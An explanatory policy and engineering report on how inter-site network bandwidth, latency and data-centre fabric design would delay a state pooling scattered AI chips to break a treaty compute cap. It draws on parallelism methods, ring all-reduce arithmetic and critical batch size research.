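# Networking limits on pooling scattered AI chips into one training run

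## Breakout time, and what scattering the chips adds to it

A compute cap is a legal or treaty limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. Developers train advanced models on thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs), and the amount of computation used to train a model is a rough guide to its abilities. The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication.

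Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed threshold of computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed specific thresholds in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* by the research institute Epoch AI, so the cap would be about a twentieth of that.

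Computation appeals to treaty designers because inspectors can check it. Scher and colleagues point out that AI chips are expensive and specialised, and that frontier development takes thousands of them. But the same draft lets people keep using existing AI models, and many of the chips that run those models can also train new ones. A state could therefore own many chips in full compliance and later decide to use them for a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for detecting hidden violations do not prevent open ones.

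### Breakout time

The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear arms control. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let the country keep some capacity to enrich uranium, but aimed to keep it at least a year away from a bomb so that other states would have time to react. That interval is the breakout time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the term to AI, where it means the time an actor would need to do a particular prohibited thing. The agenda covers separately how long a state would take to make advanced chips in secret and how long it would take to build covert data centres. For a state that already has the chips, breakout time runs from the decision to break the cap until the state has trained a frontier model, one among the most capable of its day.

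*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues for a target of two to three years. Its author wants slow institutions to have at least one real year to respond, and doubles or triples that figure because he or she distrusts any estimate of AI progress. The post measures breakout time to a dangerous capability, such as AI that improves itself unaided, which may take longer to reach than a single frontier model. It also notes an awkward difference from uranium. Existing AI models help to build their successors, whereas having half the material for a bomb does not speed up the enrichment of the other half.

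*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model that can be used to estimate the value of a month's delay. In it, two countries pause AI development while their stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months. The country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it cheated on the first day, but only 5.74 months if it cheated after two years. Deterring cheating by monitoring is worthwhile only while that catch-up time stays above 6.89 months, which in the example lasts until month 18.9. On those figures, one extra month of catch-up time, from whatever cause, would keep the agreement worthwhile for roughly four months longer. Gan assumed the payoffs and growth rates rather than measuring them, and a treaty that froze the number of chips would slow the decline in catch-up time. Still, a delay of a month or two can affect whether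 an agreement holds.

### Why the chips sit in many places

Geography could be one source of such delay. Most of the proposals depend on a deal between the United States and China, and China's chips are far apart. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese organisations can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip. ChinaTalk converts other chips by dividing their peak speed by the H100's.

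About a million of the 2.8 million are in data centres outside China, which Chinese firms reach over the internet. ChinaTalk doubts that these could be used for large training runs, because of the delay on long links. In a breakout, the host governments could also simply switch them off. The remaining 1.8 million or so are in China. Some 900,000 of those come from Chinese makers, chiefly Huawei, and the rest are split roughly equally between legal imports and smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, but calls that roughly a third of China's total, which implies a similar overall stock.

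The H100-equivalent is a poor measure of how well chips work together. China's stock includes about 116,000 H800s, and each counts as a full H100 even though the H800 is a version of the H100 whose network bandwidth Nvidia cut to satisfy American export rules.

The Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* holds an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, so housing all of mainland China's chips would take about 22 sites of that size. By contrast, the US site Colossus 2, in Memphis, is the largest in Epoch AI's *Data centers* and has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, about four-fifths of ChinaTalk's figure for all of mainland China. Chinese policy has also favoured spreading chips across many sites. More than 30 cities are developing AI computing centres, according to *China's AI compute centers*, a report by the consultancy Sinolytics, and the central government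 has encouraged local governments to build ahead of demand.

Electricity pushes the same way in every country. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts from the grid, by the estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates to 9 gigawatts for the leading machine of June 2030, about the output of nine nuclear reactors, and expects companies to spread their training over several sites for that reason. Some already do. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 in more than one data centre, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report, though neither company has disclosed the distances. (An agreement could itself change the map: the 2025 draft would allow no group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities.)

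### What happens in a training run

A model is a list of numbers called parameters, or weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Training adjusts these numbers in many small steps. In each step, the chips compute the model's predictions for a batch of data, typically text, measure the errors, and work out how much to raise or lower each parameter. This list of corrections is called the gradient. The chips apply it to finish the step, then start on the next batch.

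One chip would need centuries for a frontier run, so developers divide each batch among many copies of the model running in parallel, which is called data parallelism. Each copy computes a gradient from its own share of the data. If each applied only its own gradient, the copies would drift apart, so before the next step an operation called an all-reduce adds up the gradients and gives every copy the total. Training is synchronous when this happens at every step, and no copy can then move on until the slowest gradient has arrived. Frontier models are also too big for one chip's memory, so developers split each copy across several chips, which have to exchange intermediate results within every step.

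Because of all this waiting, chips never reach their advertised speed. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, but in an actual run it achieves only a fraction of that, called the utilisation. Scher and colleagues assume a utilisation of 50% in their cost estimates, which is at the optimistic end for a large run.

At 50% utilisation, 81,000 H100s would pass the 10^24 FLOP cap in about seven hours and match GPT-4's training in six days. A single site like Horinger could do this if its Huawei chips meet their specifications, which ChinaTalk considers an open question. A run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's would occupy that site for about 20 months, while 1.8 million H100-equivalents working together without loss could finish it in four weeks. A state would therefore have reason to pool its sites only for the runs that would carry it to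 the frontier, and the network between sites would not stop it from breaking the cap by a modest margin.

### Bandwidth, latency and three kinds of network

How long the chips wait depends on the link's bandwidth and latency. Bandwidth is the amount of data the link can carry per second, and latency is the time a piece of data takes to get from one end to the other.

If a fibre link of 400 gigabits per second joins two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, the first bit sent takes 5 milliseconds to arrive, because light travels through glass at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A one-terabyte file, which is 8,000 gigabits, takes 20 seconds to send. A second identical link would cut that to 10 seconds, but it would not shorten the 5-millisecond delay, so a message of a few bytes would arrive no sooner.

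So money and equipment can raise bandwidth, but distance sets a minimum latency. Actual latency is somewhat higher. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that every connection along the route adds a fixed delay for loading and unloading the data, and longer routes have more connections. Whether limited bandwidth or high latency does more harm depends on the traffic. An all-reduce between sites moves a few huge blocks of data, so it mostly needs bandwidth. The pieces of a single model copy constantly exchange small amounts of data, and latency slows these exchanges badly, so engineers keep the pieces close together.

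The industry sorts its networks by reach:

- A scale-up network joins the chips within one rack or pod, a group of neighbouring racks. It has by far the highest bandwidth per chip and the lowest latency, and it normally carries the traffic between the pieces of a model.
- A scale-out network joins the racks of one data centre through switches, devices that forward data between many ports.
- A scale-across network joins data centres to one another over optical fibre, across a campus or across a country.

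A state that breaks out with existing data centres already has the first two, at least where the sites were fit for training. It may lack the third, or not have enough of it. Ordinary data centres have outside connections, but their owners sized them for users' requests and file transfers rather than for exchanging gradients.

### Dispersal delay

The cost of scattering then has two parts. The state may have to obtain and install links before the run can start, and the run itself may go more slowly. Write S for the set-up time, C for the total FLOP of the run, N for the number of chips, p for the peak speed of each chip and u for the utilisation they would achieve in a single cluster. The last quantity is the efficiency factor η (the Greek letter eta): training progress per unit of computing in the scattered run, divided by the same thing in a single cluster. The time from the decision to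 the end of training is

T = S + C / (N · p · u · η)

In one big cluster η equals 1, and the run takes R = C / (N · p · u). Scattered over many sites, the same chips take R/η. The difference between the two is R(1/η − 1), the slowdown. If S₀ is the set-up time that the state would need even with all its chips in one place, for instance to clear other work off the machines, then

dispersal delay = (S − S₀) + R · (1/η − 1)

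Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run would take 100 days in a single cluster. An efficiency factor of 0.9 adds 11 days, a factor of 0.8 adds 25, and a factor of 0.5 adds 100. If the links also take 60 extra days to install, the dispersal delay at a factor of 0.8 is 85 days. Installation time doesn't depend on the length of the run, but the slowdown grows in proportion to it, so installation causes most of the delay in a short run and inefficiency causes most of it in a very long one.

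The efficiency factor covers two different losses. Chips perform fewer operations per day when they sit idle waiting for another site's gradients. A developer can avoid this wait with low-communication training, in which each site works alone for many steps before the sites combine their results. The chips then stay busy, but the model may learn less from the same number of operations, a loss that measuring utilisation alone would not detect.

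Companies' behaviour suggests that η is below 1. They keep building giant data centres despite the difficulty of powering them, which Transformer interprets as a sign that training across sites is substantially less efficient. This is weak evidence of how large the loss is. Large sites have other advantages, such as cheaper construction per chip, and a firm that competes on cost will avoid an inefficiency that a government might readily accept during a breakout.

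The formula's simplifications mostly make it overstate the delay. It assumes that training starts only after set-up ends, but a state could begin training at the sites that are already connected and add the others as their links came up. It could leave out small or remote sites, accepting a lower N for a better η. It could also truck the chips to one place, if it had a building with enough power, which would limit the delay to the time the move took. And because breakout time is counted from the decision to break the cap, any fibre or switches installed earlier for ordinary commercial reasons add nothing to it. Power supply, access to training data and software, and the speed of construction also affect breakout time, but dispersal delay excludes them because they would matter even if every chip sat in one building.

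## How much data a training run has to exchange

How much data sites must exchange depends on how the developer divides the work. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to divide it and argues that there are no others. Nearly all the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication. A developer can split a single multiplication along the batch or the matrix, or assign different multiplications to different chips.

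### Four ways to divide the work

A language model is a stack of layers, often 60 to 100. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A list of numbers represents each token, and each layer turns that list into a new one of the same length. These intermediate lists are called activations. In a training step, the activations move up through the layers (the forward pass), and then the error signals used to compute the gradient move back down (the backward pass).

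In data parallelism, the copies of the model exchange only gradients, once per step.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a consecutive set of layers. The first group passes its activations to the second, and the error signals later come back the same way. If the whole batch moved through at once, only one group would be working at a time, so developers split the batch into microbatches that follow one another. With p groups and m microbatches, the chips in a simple schedule sit idle for (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time, which is 75% for four groups and one microbatch and 20% for four groups and twelve. Newer schedules can remove this idle time almost completely.

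Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across chips. Each chip holds only part of a layer's result, so the chips need an all-reduce in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, before they can continue.

Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many blocks, called experts, and the model routes each token to only a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, so each token's activations travel to the chosen experts and back in every layer.

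*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a real model of this kind. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and 61 layers, represents each token by 7,168 numbers between layers, and was trained on batches of up to 94.4 million tokens. Putting these figures into Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas gives a rough estimate of the traffic if two sites split the model and sent every number at 16 bits.

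| Method | What crosses between the sites | How often | Terabits each way per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Activations and error signals at one boundary | Every microbatch | 11 |
| Data | Gradients | Once per step | 26 |
| Expert | Activations of tokens whose expert is at the other site | Every layer | 325 or more |
| Tensor | Partial results | Every layer, in both passes | 1,300 |

The formulas describe a simplified model that uses one expert per token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses six, so its real expert traffic would be higher.

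Tensor parallelism also suffers badly from latency. An all-reduce among eight GPUs in one server takes about 10 microseconds, but light takes 5,000 microseconds (5 milliseconds) to travel through 1,000 kilometres of fibre. A single matrix multiplication in a large run lasts one to ten milliseconds, so over that distance the chips could spend about as long waiting as working, even with unlimited bandwidth. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside a rack or pod. Expert parallelism can extend further, but it still needs a fast network. *DeepSeek-V4* calculates that hiding this traffic behind computation takes one gigabyte per second of bandwidth for every 6.1 trillion operations per second, or about 160 gigabytes per second for a chip as fast as an H100.

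Pipeline parallelism sends the least data here, and a state could use it between sites. It also scales well, because enlarging a model's layers increases the computation faster than the size of the activations. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calls this the square-cube law. But each site's share of the layers has to match its speed, and if one site fails, part of the model is missing, whereas with data parallelism the remaining sites still hold complete copies. With data parallelism, the gradient also stays the same size however large the batch is, so a larger batch gives the sites more work between exchanges without adding to the traffic.

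### The ring all-reduce

Suppose sites A, B, C and D form a ring, and each has computed a gradient from its own data. Each site cuts its gradient into four equal blocks, numbered the same way.

1. A sends its block 1 to B. At the same moment B sends block 2 to C, C sends block 3 to D, and D sends block 4 to A.
2. Each site adds the block it has received to its own block of the same number and passes the sum on. After three rounds of sending, block 1 has gone from A through B and C to D, which now holds the total for that block. Each of the other sites likewise holds one finished total.
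3. The finished blocks go round the ring for three more rounds. This time the sites copy them instead of adding, and at the end every site has all four totals.

Each site has sent six quarter-size blocks, or 1.5 times the size of the gradient. With M participants there are M blocks and 2(M − 1) rounds, so each participant sends

2(M − 1)/M × the size of the gradient.

Each site in the ring sends one gradient's worth of data when there are two sites, 1.5 when there are four and 1.9 when there are twenty. The amount never reaches 2, so adding sites hardly increases what each must send. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that sites passing partial sums among themselves cannot send less than this, although network devices that add the gradients can roughly halve the load.

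The number of rounds grows with the number of sites, and each round adds the latency of a link. Sites can send half of the data clockwise around the ring and half anticlockwise, as Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes in its design for 23 American sites. Each direction of a link then carries slightly less than one gradient per step.

### A trillion parameters between two sites

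A model with a trillion parameters has a gradient of a trillion numbers, or 16 terabits at 16 bits per number. Two sites training it with data parallelism must each send 16 terabits per step.

To estimate how long the two sites have to exchange data, suppose that each has 60,000 H100s running at 50% utilisation and that the model is dense, meaning every parameter is used to process every token. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. For a model with one trillion parameters, a batch of 100 million tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which the two sites together perform in ten seconds.

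| Link between the sites | Time to exchange gradients | Share of time spent computing, if the chips wait |
|---|---|---|
| 25 Gbit/s | 640 seconds | 1.5% |
| 1 Tbit/s | 16 seconds | 38% |
| 50 Tbit/s | 0.32 seconds | 97% |

The last column is the efficiency factor η for a run that exchanges gradients at every step. The 5 milliseconds of latency over 1,000 kilometres barely affect it.

The chips don't have to wait for the whole exchange, because the backward pass finishes the gradients of the last layers first and the sites can send those while they compute the rest. This overlap helps most when the link is already nearly fast enough. At 1 Tbit/s, the exchange takes 16 seconds for every ten seconds of computing, so even full overlap could not raise η above about 0.62. Without overlap, keeping the loss to 5% requires a link of about 32 Tbit/s.

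Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this method. Epoch AI calculated that training DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, would have taken 5,000 years if full 32-bit gradients had been exchanged at 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed.

Mixture-of-experts models have to exchange more data per operation than dense models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, so the chips do the computation of a 49-billion-parameter model. But a batch of 94 million tokens will normally use every expert, so the sites have to exchange gradients for all 1.6 trillion parameters. That is 33 times the traffic per operation of a dense model, compared with 18 times for DeepSeek-V3.

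The 120,000 chips in the example would finish a DeepSeek-V4-Pro step in less than half a second, and the exchange would take slightly longer than that even at 50 Tbit/s. This comparison overstates the difficulty for a breakout. The same chips would finish training the model in about two days, so a state with that many chips would probably train a model with more active parameters on larger batches, which would make each step longer.

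Developers can also shrink the gradient by using fewer bits for each number. DeepSeek halved the traffic for its experts by sending 16 bits per number instead of 32. It avoided the ring because rounding errors would have built up as a partial sum passed from chip to chip. Instead, each chip received the separate pieces and added them at 32 bits.

### Critical batch size

A larger batch allows more computing time per exchange, so a state with slow links would want a very large one, but increasing the batch size has diminishing returns. A gradient is an estimate, computed from a sample of text, of the direction in which to move the parameters. While batches are small, doubling them makes each step about twice as useful and halves the number of steps needed. Once the estimate is accurate, more text hardly improves it. The critical batch size is roughly the size at which this change begins.

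Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use a standard formula for the trade-off, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018. Let D be the number of tokens needed to reach a given quality with batch size B, and S the number of steps. Then

D = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit) and S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B),

where D_min is the fewest tokens that could suffice and S_min the fewest steps. At the critical size, training takes twice the minimum of both. A batch four times larger raises the tokens to 5 × D_min and only lowers the steps to 1.25 × S_min. No batch, however large, gets the steps below S_min, and the sites must exchange gradients at every one of them.

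If the critical batch size is 100 million tokens, doubling the batch from that size cuts the number of exchanges by a quarter but requires 50% more tokens. Over the same 1 Tbit/s link, the whole run takes about 4% longer if the chips wait for each exchange.

The average time available per step is the length of the run divided by the number of steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 350,000 steps at its largest batch size. A 100-day run would allow about 25 seconds per step, and a four-week run about 7. So the faster a state tries to finish, the more bandwidth it needs between its sites.

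In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size depends on the amount of training data and hardly at all on the size of the model. They set the threshold lower, at the batch size that needs 20% more steps than perfect scaling would predict, but found nearly the same growth rate as Bergsma and colleagues. In both studies, the critical size rises roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. If the batch grows at that rate, the number of steps also rises with the square root, so a run on four times the data needs twice as many exchanges.

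Extrapolating from this rule, Epoch AI estimates a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens. If that run lasted 100 days, each step could take 4.8 seconds. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was trained on 33 trillion tokens, the same rule gives a critical batch size of about 140 million tokens, somewhat above the 94.4 million that DeepSeek used.

That estimate extrapolates far beyond the small models used in the experiments, and some results point to smaller batches. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took partly trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and continued training them with different batch sizes. The critical size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens. They are unsure whether this pattern fits the square-root rule, but it led them to start with small batches and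 enlarge them during training, which matched an earlier run's quality with 43% fewer steps. In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) models the effects of batch size and step count separately. Extended to 33 trillion training tokens, his formula puts the batch size that gives the best model at about 30 million tokens. This is the optimal size rather than the critical one, and a developer who wanted to finish training sooner would use larger batches.

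### Are there limits even inside one cluster?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used the critical batch size to argue that training runs would hit a ceiling even in a single data centre.

1. A run has to finish in a fixed time, which they set at three months.
2. A larger model needs more data. They assume 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation.
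3. The batch cannot grow as fast as the data. Their simple calculations hold it at 4 million tokens, so larger runs need more steps.
4. The steps must follow one another, and so must the layers within a step. They assume 100 layers.
5. A larger run therefore has less time for each layer of each step, and meeting the deadline takes more chips, each working on a smaller piece of every multiplication.
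6. Cutting a multiplication into smaller pieces reduces the computation per piece faster than the data that has to move in and out. An H100 already waits for its own memory when the matrices measure much less than about 900 by 900.

On these premises, clusters of H100s would start to lose efficiency at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a thousand times the compute used to train GPT-4. A faster network would raise that threshold until latency became the limit. Starting a multiplication and passing on its result takes at least about 9 microseconds, however small the multiplication. This delay would limit training runs to about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, no matter how many chips were added.

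Both limits depend most on premise 3, because they grow with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress this dependence. In their full simulation, where the batch size grows as the 1/6 power of total computation, efficiency starts to fall at 2 × 10^28 FLOP. With a faster rule from an earlier DeepSeek paper, about the 1/3 power, it starts to fall at 3 × 10^33 FLOP. The later finding that the critical batch size follows the square root of the data implies a power of about 1/4 under their second premise, halfway between those two powers.

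In practice, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest batch was 24 times the assumed 4 million tokens. That alone would raise the limits for a dense model more than 500-fold. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula divides this gain by the model's sparsity ratio, which is 33 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the limits would still rise about 17-fold.

They also doubted that second-order optimisers would ever be practical for frontier runs. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, and second-order ones also take account of how the gradient changes as the parameters change. Essential AI's *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) tested Muon, a simple second-order optimiser, on models of up to 4 billion parameters and batches of up to 16 million tokens. AdamW, the standard optimiser, needed more data to reach the same quality, and its relative disadvantage did not shrink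 as the batches grew. DeepSeek has since used Muon for most of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so that doubt no longer holds. It is less clear how far Muon raises the usable batch size at that scale.

The 2024 calculation assumed servers of eight GPUs, with a fast network inside each server and a much slower one between servers. Nvidia's newer NVL72 racks put 72 GPUs on one fast network, which leaves less traffic for the slower one. In the simulation, extending the fast network to every H100 in the cluster raised the efficiency threshold from 2 × 10^28 to 4 × 10^29 FLOP.

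These ceilings are too high to matter much for a breakout. A run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's would take about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, a tenth of even the original threshold. The calculation also leaves out long-distance links. Their latency affects data parallelism less than any other method, since it incurs the network delay only twice per batch by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's count, or about 10 milliseconds in total for two sites 1,000 kilometres apart.

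## The network inside one data centre

The examples so far have treated each site as one fast machine. That is accurate only if the site's network lets tens of thousands of chips exchange data at high speed, and not every building full of AI chips has such a network.

Training clusters normally have two networks, as Gangidi, Miao and colleagues (2024) explain in *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale*. The front-end network brings in training data and saves copies of the model. The back-end network, which engineers call a fabric, carries only the traffic between GPUs, and each GPU connects to it through its own network card.

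### How switches join 65,536 chips

A switch built on a 51.2 Tbit/s chip, the fastest kind in volume production until 2026, has 64 ports of 800 Gbit/s. To connect more than 64 devices, engineers arrange switches in tiers. In a leaf-and-spine network, the devices plug into leaf switches, and spine switches connect the leaves. Each leaf uses half its ports for devices and half for links to the spine, so as much data can leave the leaf as its devices can send. If each switch has k ports, a leaf serves k/2 devices and a spine switch can reach k leaves, so the network can connect up to k²/2 devices, or 2,048 with 64-port switches.

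A third tier extends the design. Al-Fares, Loukissas and Vahdat (2008), in *A Scalable, Commodity Data Center Network Architecture*, worked out the standard version, called a fat-tree:

1. A pod contains k/2 leaf switches and k/2 middle switches, and every leaf has a link to every middle switch. The pod serves k/2 × k/2 = k²/4 devices.
2. Each middle switch has k/2 ports left over, which gives the pod k²/4 links upwards.
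3. Those links go to k²/4 core switches, one link to each. A core switch has k ports and uses one per pod, so the network can have k pods.
4. The total is k × k²/4 = k³/4 devices. The pods contain k² switches and the core another k²/4, which makes 5k²/4.

With 64-port switches, the network connects 65,536 devices using 5,120 switches. In principle, every device can send at full speed to any other at the same time.

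The design has as many links between each pair of adjacent tiers as it has devices, so each device accounts for three links: one to its leaf, one from leaf to middle and one from middle to core. Each end of an optical link needs a transceiver, a plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light and back. If every link is optical, the network needs six transceivers per device, or 393,216 in total. Meta uses copper cable within the rack, which lowers the figure to four per device.

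The fat-tree formulas closely match a real cluster. Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* describes the company's cluster of 4,088 H100s on a three-tier network with 320 switches and over 12,000 connections. For 4,096 devices and 64-port switches, the formulas give 320 switches and 12,288 links.

### More ports, fewer tiers

With k ports per switch, a three-tier network needs 5/k switches per device and a two-tier network needs 3/k, so more ports and fewer tiers both reduce the switch count. Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, explain how OpenAI and Microsoft achieved both without a faster switch. The companies split each GPU's 800 Gbit/s connection into eight of 100 Gbit/s, and ran each switch with 512 ports at 100 Gbit/s instead of 64 at 800 Gbit/s. This creates eight separate parallel networks, called planes. Each plane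 needs only two tiers to connect 512²/2 = 131,072 GPUs. The design uses two-thirds as many optics and three-fifths as many switches as a three-tier network with the same bandwidth.

The newest switch chips double the capacity. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 handles 102.4 Tbit/s, and Converge Digest's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6, the First 102.4 Tbps Data Center Switch* (2026) reported in March that it was shipping in production volume. Cisco announced a rival in February 2026, and Marvell was about to send out samples of its own in July, according to Morgan's *Marvell Brings Radix, Low Latency, And Bandwidth To Bear With Teralynx T100* (2026). A Broadcom manager told Gazettabyte that, to avoid a third tier of switches, the company's design also relies on parallel planes that each add 200 Gbit/s per accelerator.

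| Switch chip | Ports used | Tiers | Most devices at 800 Gbit/s each | Switches per 1,000 devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.2 Tbit/s | 64 at 800 Gbit/s | 3 | 65,536 | 78 |
| 51.2 Tbit/s, eight planes | 512 at 100 Gbit/s | 2 | 131,072 | 47 |
| 102.4 Tbit/s | 128 at 800 Gbit/s | 3 | 524,288 | 39 |
| 102.4 Tbit/s, four planes | 512 at 200 Gbit/s | 2 | 131,072 | 23 |

A state that had to build a data centre's network in a hurry would need less than a third as many switches if it could get the newest kind, but it could still build it with older ones.

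### InfiniBand, Ethernet and optical circuit switches

Ordinary network traffic passes through a server's main processor, which copies the data several times. Training fabrics avoid this with remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which the network card reads and writes GPU memory directly. *InfiniBand vs Ethernet for Multi-Node LLM Fine-Tuning*, a write-up of tests on rented cloud servers, reports that two eight-GPU servers exchanged 392 gigabytes per second over their RDMA fabric and 3.19 over the ordinary network, a 122-fold difference. Most of the difference came from the hardware, since the fabric's eight 400 Gbit/s links per server had forty times the capacity of the ordinary network's single 80 Gbit/s connection. The remaining factor of three came from the processor's handling of the data.

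InfiniBand is a complete RDMA system with its own cards, cables and switches, and central software manages the whole network. Its switches can also add up gradients as they pass through. *ScaleAcross* (2026), a paper on multi-site training, treats this as the best performance available for such operations. The alternative, RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE), sends the same kind of traffic through Ethernet switches, which many companies make. RoCE is slightly slower, with delays of 3.6 to 5.6 microseconds compared with 2.8 to 3.7 for InfiniBand, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). An extra microsecond or two matters for tensor and expert parallelism but hardly affects an exchange of gradients that lasts a tenth of a second.

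Ethernet's more serious weakness has been congestion. Standard Ethernet sends all the packets of one transfer along one path, so two large transfers on the same path slow each other down, even when other paths are idle, and this delays the whole training run. Nvidia (2024) reported that standard Ethernet achieved 60% throughput in a very large cluster and its own improved version 95%, but Nvidia sells the improved version and so has a commercial interest in the comparison.

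Newer protocols spread each transfer's packets over hundreds of paths and stop using any path that fails. Araujo and colleagues report that OpenAI has trained its latest frontier models this way. DeepSeek's 2025 judgement that RoCE could not fully meet the needs of large AI systems is therefore out of date for anyone with the new equipment. Meta (2026) has developed a similar protocol, which kept about 86% of its throughput in a 64-server test when 1% of packets were lost. Many scientific computing centres and some AI ones still prefer InfiniBand, according to Morgan's *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking* (2026).

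Google links each of its TPUs directly to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, and joins blocks of the grid with optical circuit switches. Each switch steers light from one fibre into another, typically with tiny mirrors. It doesn't read packets, so it can't send each one to a different destination. A connection stays in place until an operator changes it. Operators can use the switches to choose the shape of the network before a run or to bypass broken chips. The grid needs far fewer packet switches, and its links between neighbours suit a ring all-reduce. It is weaker for expert parallelism, where any chip may have to send to any other. *RailX* (2025), a proposed design with 128-port circuit switches, would join 65,536 chips, and the bandwidth between the two halves of its network would be an eighth of a full fat-tree's.

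### Oversubscription

Owners of packet-switched networks can also save money by giving the upper tiers less bandwidth than the devices below could use, which is called oversubscription. At 5:1 oversubscription, chips in different parts of the network may get only 20% of their cards' speed when all of them send at once. With 7:1 oversubscription in the top tier, a 65,536-device network needs about 3,400 switches instead of 5,120, and 4.3 transceivers per device instead of six.

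Meta built its cluster of 24,000 GPUs like this and trained a large version of Llama 3 on 16,000 of them. The top tier had 7:1 oversubscription, according to *meta's h100 clusters*, a page of technical notes. Gangidi and colleagues describe how the software that assigns work to machines keeps as much traffic as possible below that tier. They found that all-reduce tolerates oversubscription, but exchanges in which every chip sends data to every other chip need full bandwidth.

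The trillion-parameter example from the previous section shows why. Suppose its 120,000 H100s sit in one building, in 40 blocks of 3,000, and each GPU has a 400 Gbit/s network card. Each block adds up its own gradients, then exchanges only the total with the other blocks, sending about 31 terabits. At 7:1, a block can send 171 Tbit/s upwards, so the exchange takes 0.18 seconds. Even if all the chips wait for the exchange, it adds less than 2% to a ten-second step.

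Expert parallelism would suffer far more. By DeepSeek's rule, this traffic requires 160 gigabytes per second. An H100's network card delivers only 50, and with 7:1 oversubscription only about 7 would get through the top tier. Developers therefore have to keep the experts of each model copy close together. As long as they can, a cheap upper tier does little harm.

### Which chips already sit in a fabric fit for training?

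A former training cluster needs no new equipment if its owner hasn't removed the switches or divided the machines among customers. Operators would have to clear other work off it and check for faults. An old network may be more reliable than a new one, since Meta (2024) found that network cable failures are most common early in a server's life.

Large inference sites, which run finished models for users, are harder to judge. Each copy of a model runs on one group of chips, often a few dozen, and the groups don't need to exchange data, so an owner can install fast links within each group and a low-bandwidth network between groups. Even within a group, a cheaper network may be enough. *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026) found that a cheaper network could match an expensive one when serving DeepSeek-V3 on 64 H100s, if communication overlapped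 with computation.

Suppose such a site has 60,000 H100s in servers of eight, and each server has a single 100 Gbit/s connection to the rest of the building. At a common estimate of 16 bytes per parameter, training a trillion-parameter model takes roughly 16 terabytes of memory, so each copy of the model needs at least 200 H100s. If each copy is spread over 32 servers as a pipeline, each server holds half a terabit of gradient and has to send about one terabit per all-reduce.

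The exchange takes ten seconds, and computing a batch of 100 million tokens takes 20 seconds. If the chips wait for the exchange to finish, the efficiency factor is about 0.67, ignoring any idle time in the pipeline. At the 25 Gbit/s that ordinary software achieved in the cloud test, the factor would be 0.34. With a 400 Gbit/s card for every GPU, the exchange would take a third of a second.

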